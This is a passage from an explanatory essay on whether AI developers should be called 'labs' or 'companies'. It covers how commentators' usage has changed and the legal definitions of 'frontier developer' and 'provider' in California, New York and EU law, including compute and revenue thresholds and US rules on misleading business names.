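| Provider, in EU law | Anyone who supplies an AI model or system under their own name | Organisations that release nothing | Supplying a service |

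"Frontier AI company" answers Werner's objection that "AI company" is too broad, but "frontier" is also a little flattering because it suggests pioneers. "Developer" is more neutral, but AI companies also use it for customers who write software with their models, as in a headline about OpenAI cutting prices for developers.

Journalists can often avoid choosing a term by naming the owner or the product, as in "Google's AI division" or "the company that makes Claude". The legal form is worth adding when a story is about who can overrule whom. For researchers, the best term is "frontier developer", with a sentence on which organisations they included, because the phrase's legal meaning is narrower than its ordinary one.

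### Who has changed their usage

Some of the people who write most about these companies now use "lab" less. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, wrote of "leading AI labs" in a June 2023 review of jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A later version used "frontier AI companies" and added Meta, Mistral and xAI as contenders. It was also more cautious about the harm such jobs might do. 80,000 Hours does not appear to have explained the change of wording, so the new term may reflect that caution or just the longer list.

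LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, renamed its topic page on these companies from "AI Frontier Labs" to *Frontier AI Companies*. The forum member Raemon had used the original title. An editor's note in the page's history calls it "a bad name" and suggests the present one as "more standard". The reason given was common usage, not any effect on trust. Raemon and ryan_greenblatt, who last updated the page in October 2024, kept "frontier lab" and "AI lab" as alternative names, and the text still refers to "people outside the labs".

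Zach Stein-Perlman had the same argument with readers about AI Lab Watch, a website he launched in 2024 to track what the developers do about safety. One reader objected that "lab" suggested small projects rather than "multibillion dollar corporate behemoths". Others proposed names including "AI Corporation Watch" and "AI Juggernaut Watch", while another participant liked "lab" because it has one syllable. Stein-Perlman agreed that "company" was more accurate for most audiences, but his friends usually said "the labs", and he thought the two words were about equally good. He rejected "juggernaut" and "mega-corp" because he thought they were also misleading.

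Stein-Perlman kept the site's name, but several of his later posts have "AI companies" in their titles. His case suggests that specialists still use "lab" out of habit and because it is short, even when they accept the criticism of it. He also saw that a term can mislead by making the companies sound either too innocent or too sinister, so a writer who rejects "lab" as too innocent has no good reason to pick a replacement for its sinister sound.

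The developers have not dropped the word either. Anthropic formally describes itself as a "company" but uses "labs" for the industry. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which it promises the public a view inside "frontier AI labs". Three months later Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that "labs rarely share this kind of data" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These uses support Dahlgren's claim that the companies "call themselves AI labs" better than anything in their founding statements does.

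News organisations appear to have no published rule on whether to write "lab" or "company", which would explain why Fortune and Fox Business described the same Anthropic filing so differently on the same day. The Associated Press warns reporters against giving AI systems human characteristics, but its guidance on AI is not known to cover this choice.

### "Frontier developer" in California and New York

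The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, uses the term "frontier developer" rather than "lab" or "company", and defines it by what the developer has done. A frontier developer is a person, which in law includes an organisation, who has trained or begun to train a "frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks.

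To reach 10^26 operations, a developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed. This total of operations includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so Google's revenue counts towards Google DeepMind's total and SpaceX's revenue towards xAI's. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models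 they use internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same terms. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version covered "large developers", defined as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses California's revenue test instead. A company that spent $1 billion on training and sold nothing would have been a large developer under the original version but is not a large frontier developer under the amended one. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product for years, could benefit from this change.

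The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. It gives developers 72 hours, not 15 days, to report an incident. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has three provisions that bear on names and ownership:

- "Person" covers companies, partnerships, associations and any other nongovernmental organisation, so nonprofit status is no escape.
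- Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.
- A large frontier developer must file a statement listing every name it does business under. If it is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a listed company need only list holders of 50% or more.

The university exemption depends on accreditation and the work itself, so a business cannot get it by adopting an academic name. While OpenAI remains private, the ownership rule will require it to identify more of its owners to the state than Anthropic will have to.

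The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A start-up that uses 10^24 operations to adapt another developer's very large model should not count as one either, because the definition depends on how much computing the start-up itself has used or intends to use.

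### "Provider" in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the supply of AI, regardless of who trained it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work without supplying it to others.

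The European term "provider" covers a partly different set of organisations from California's "frontier developer". A firm that builds a legal-advice service on Claude is the provider of that service, though Anthropic trained the model. A government agency can also be a provider. But the European definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company that trained a huge model and kept it for research could be a frontier developer in California without being a provider in Europe.

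The EU's stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A provider may contest this presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

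### Does the computing threshold find the frontier?

In the post where he referred to "labs", Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The American laws also count that work, so the figure can fairly be compared with their threshold. Most Claude models released that year were therefore not "frontier models" under either law, though some were at the frontier in the ordinary sense.

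Anthropic itself is very probably still covered. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who replied to backslashN on LessWrong, guesses that the company's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have used more. Anthropic also published a compliance plan under the California law in December 2025, which suggests that it regards itself as a frontier developer.

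A developer qualifies by training just one model above the compute threshold. Suppose it trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations and a year later releases model B, which is more capable but took only 8 × 10^25. The developer keeps its legal status, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no time limit. But most of its duties apply only to frontier models. It must publish a report when it releases A, but not when it releases B. It must report a critical safety incident involving A, but California only "encourages" it to report one involving B. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies only to risk from frontier models.

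If B were a modified version of A, the operations spent on A would count towards B's total, and B would be a frontier model too. B's status is less clear if the developer trains it from scratch on answers that A produced, a common way to make a smaller model, because the definition doesn't mention computing spent on a separate model used to produce training data. A developer that had never trained A, and was not training anything larger than B, would not be a frontier developer, even if B were the best model in the world.

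A fixed computing threshold can also cover too many organisations. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting its threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern is reasonable because a training run of that size gets cheaper as chips improve. But better training methods let developers build stronger models with less computing, so raising the threshold to spare start-ups would exempt more of the leading companies' models. A revenue test like California's addresses his concern more directly, since it can spare small firms without exempting a large firm's efficient models.

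From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). One aim is for "frontier developer" to apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

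Computing does well on the first two criteria, since a developer plans a training run before it starts, but it does worse on the third. Nesov, a well-informed outsider, had estimated that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's post, he thought several of them had probably used less than 10^26, so his estimate for those models was apparently too high by a factor of three or more. Tests of what a finished model can do would come closer to what the public cares about, but a developer would not know the results until after training.

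California's legislature would have to pass any change to the definitions. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act, and it can also designate individual models, which lets it deal with a small but very capable one.

### Names that need permission

Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have a general rule restricting "lab" or "laboratory" in business names, though both restrict some other words that suggest official or academic standing.

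A British company needs government approval to use certain sensitive words in its name, including "institute", "university", "charity" and "foundation". Companies House, which registers companies, normally allows "institute" only for organisations that carry out research at the highest level or for professional bodies of the highest standing. An AI developer would therefore have to provide evidence to call itself an institute, but not to call itself a lab. The government can also order a company to change its registered name if the name is so misleading about the company's activities that it is likely to harm the public. In principle, this power could apply to a name containing "lab", but someone would have to show that harm was likely.

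American rules on business names vary by state. Delaware generally reserves "bank" for regulated banks but exempts names that clearly have nothing to do with banking. In New York, a business needs the state's permission to call itself a university or college. Donald Trump's property seminar business was called Trump University until 2010, when it changed its name to Trump Entrepreneur Initiative after New York's education department objected.

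In the United States, medical laboratories that test human samples need federal certification, whatever they call themselves. German law forbids company names that mislead people about important facts of the business, and courts have sometimes objected to private firms that used "Institut" in a way that suggested a public or academic body. A similar argument against "lab" would be harder to make, because many ordinary businesses use the word, including photo labs and dental labs.

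### What a complaint about "lab" would have to prove

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices even where no rule bans a particular word. Under its 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

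A complaint would first have to identify a claim that the company itself made, so Fortune calling Anthropic an "AI lab" would not count. A complaint would be easier to make about Thinking Machines Lab or Meta Superintelligence Labs, because the word is in their names. A sales page on which a developer called itself a lab would also count.

The complaint would next have to show what reasonable customers take "lab" to mean. If they understand only that the organisation does experiments, the claim is true. For the complaint to hold, the word would have to convey something false, such as that the developer is a charity, belongs to a university or has its work independently reviewed. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a price list and a subscribe button beside the word would weaken the case. A survey could test what customers understand, but no published experiment has yet measured how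 "AI lab" affects people's judgements.

Finally, the false impression would have to matter to a purchase. Customers might, for instance, share medical records with a chatbot because they believed a research institution ran it. If the word only made people think more kindly of the industry, it could still affect politics but would be a poor basis for a consumer complaint.

The FTC has won a case over company names on similar reasoning. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Royal Milling Co.* (1933), several flour sellers had "milling" in their names although they only blended flour that other firms had ground. The Supreme Court agreed that the names misled buyers. AI developers are in a stronger position than those sellers because they carry out the research that "lab" suggests. Even if a complaint against an AI developer succeeded, the company might keep its name. The Court thought that banning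 the flour sellers' names went too far, and it let them add words explaining that they did not grind wheat.
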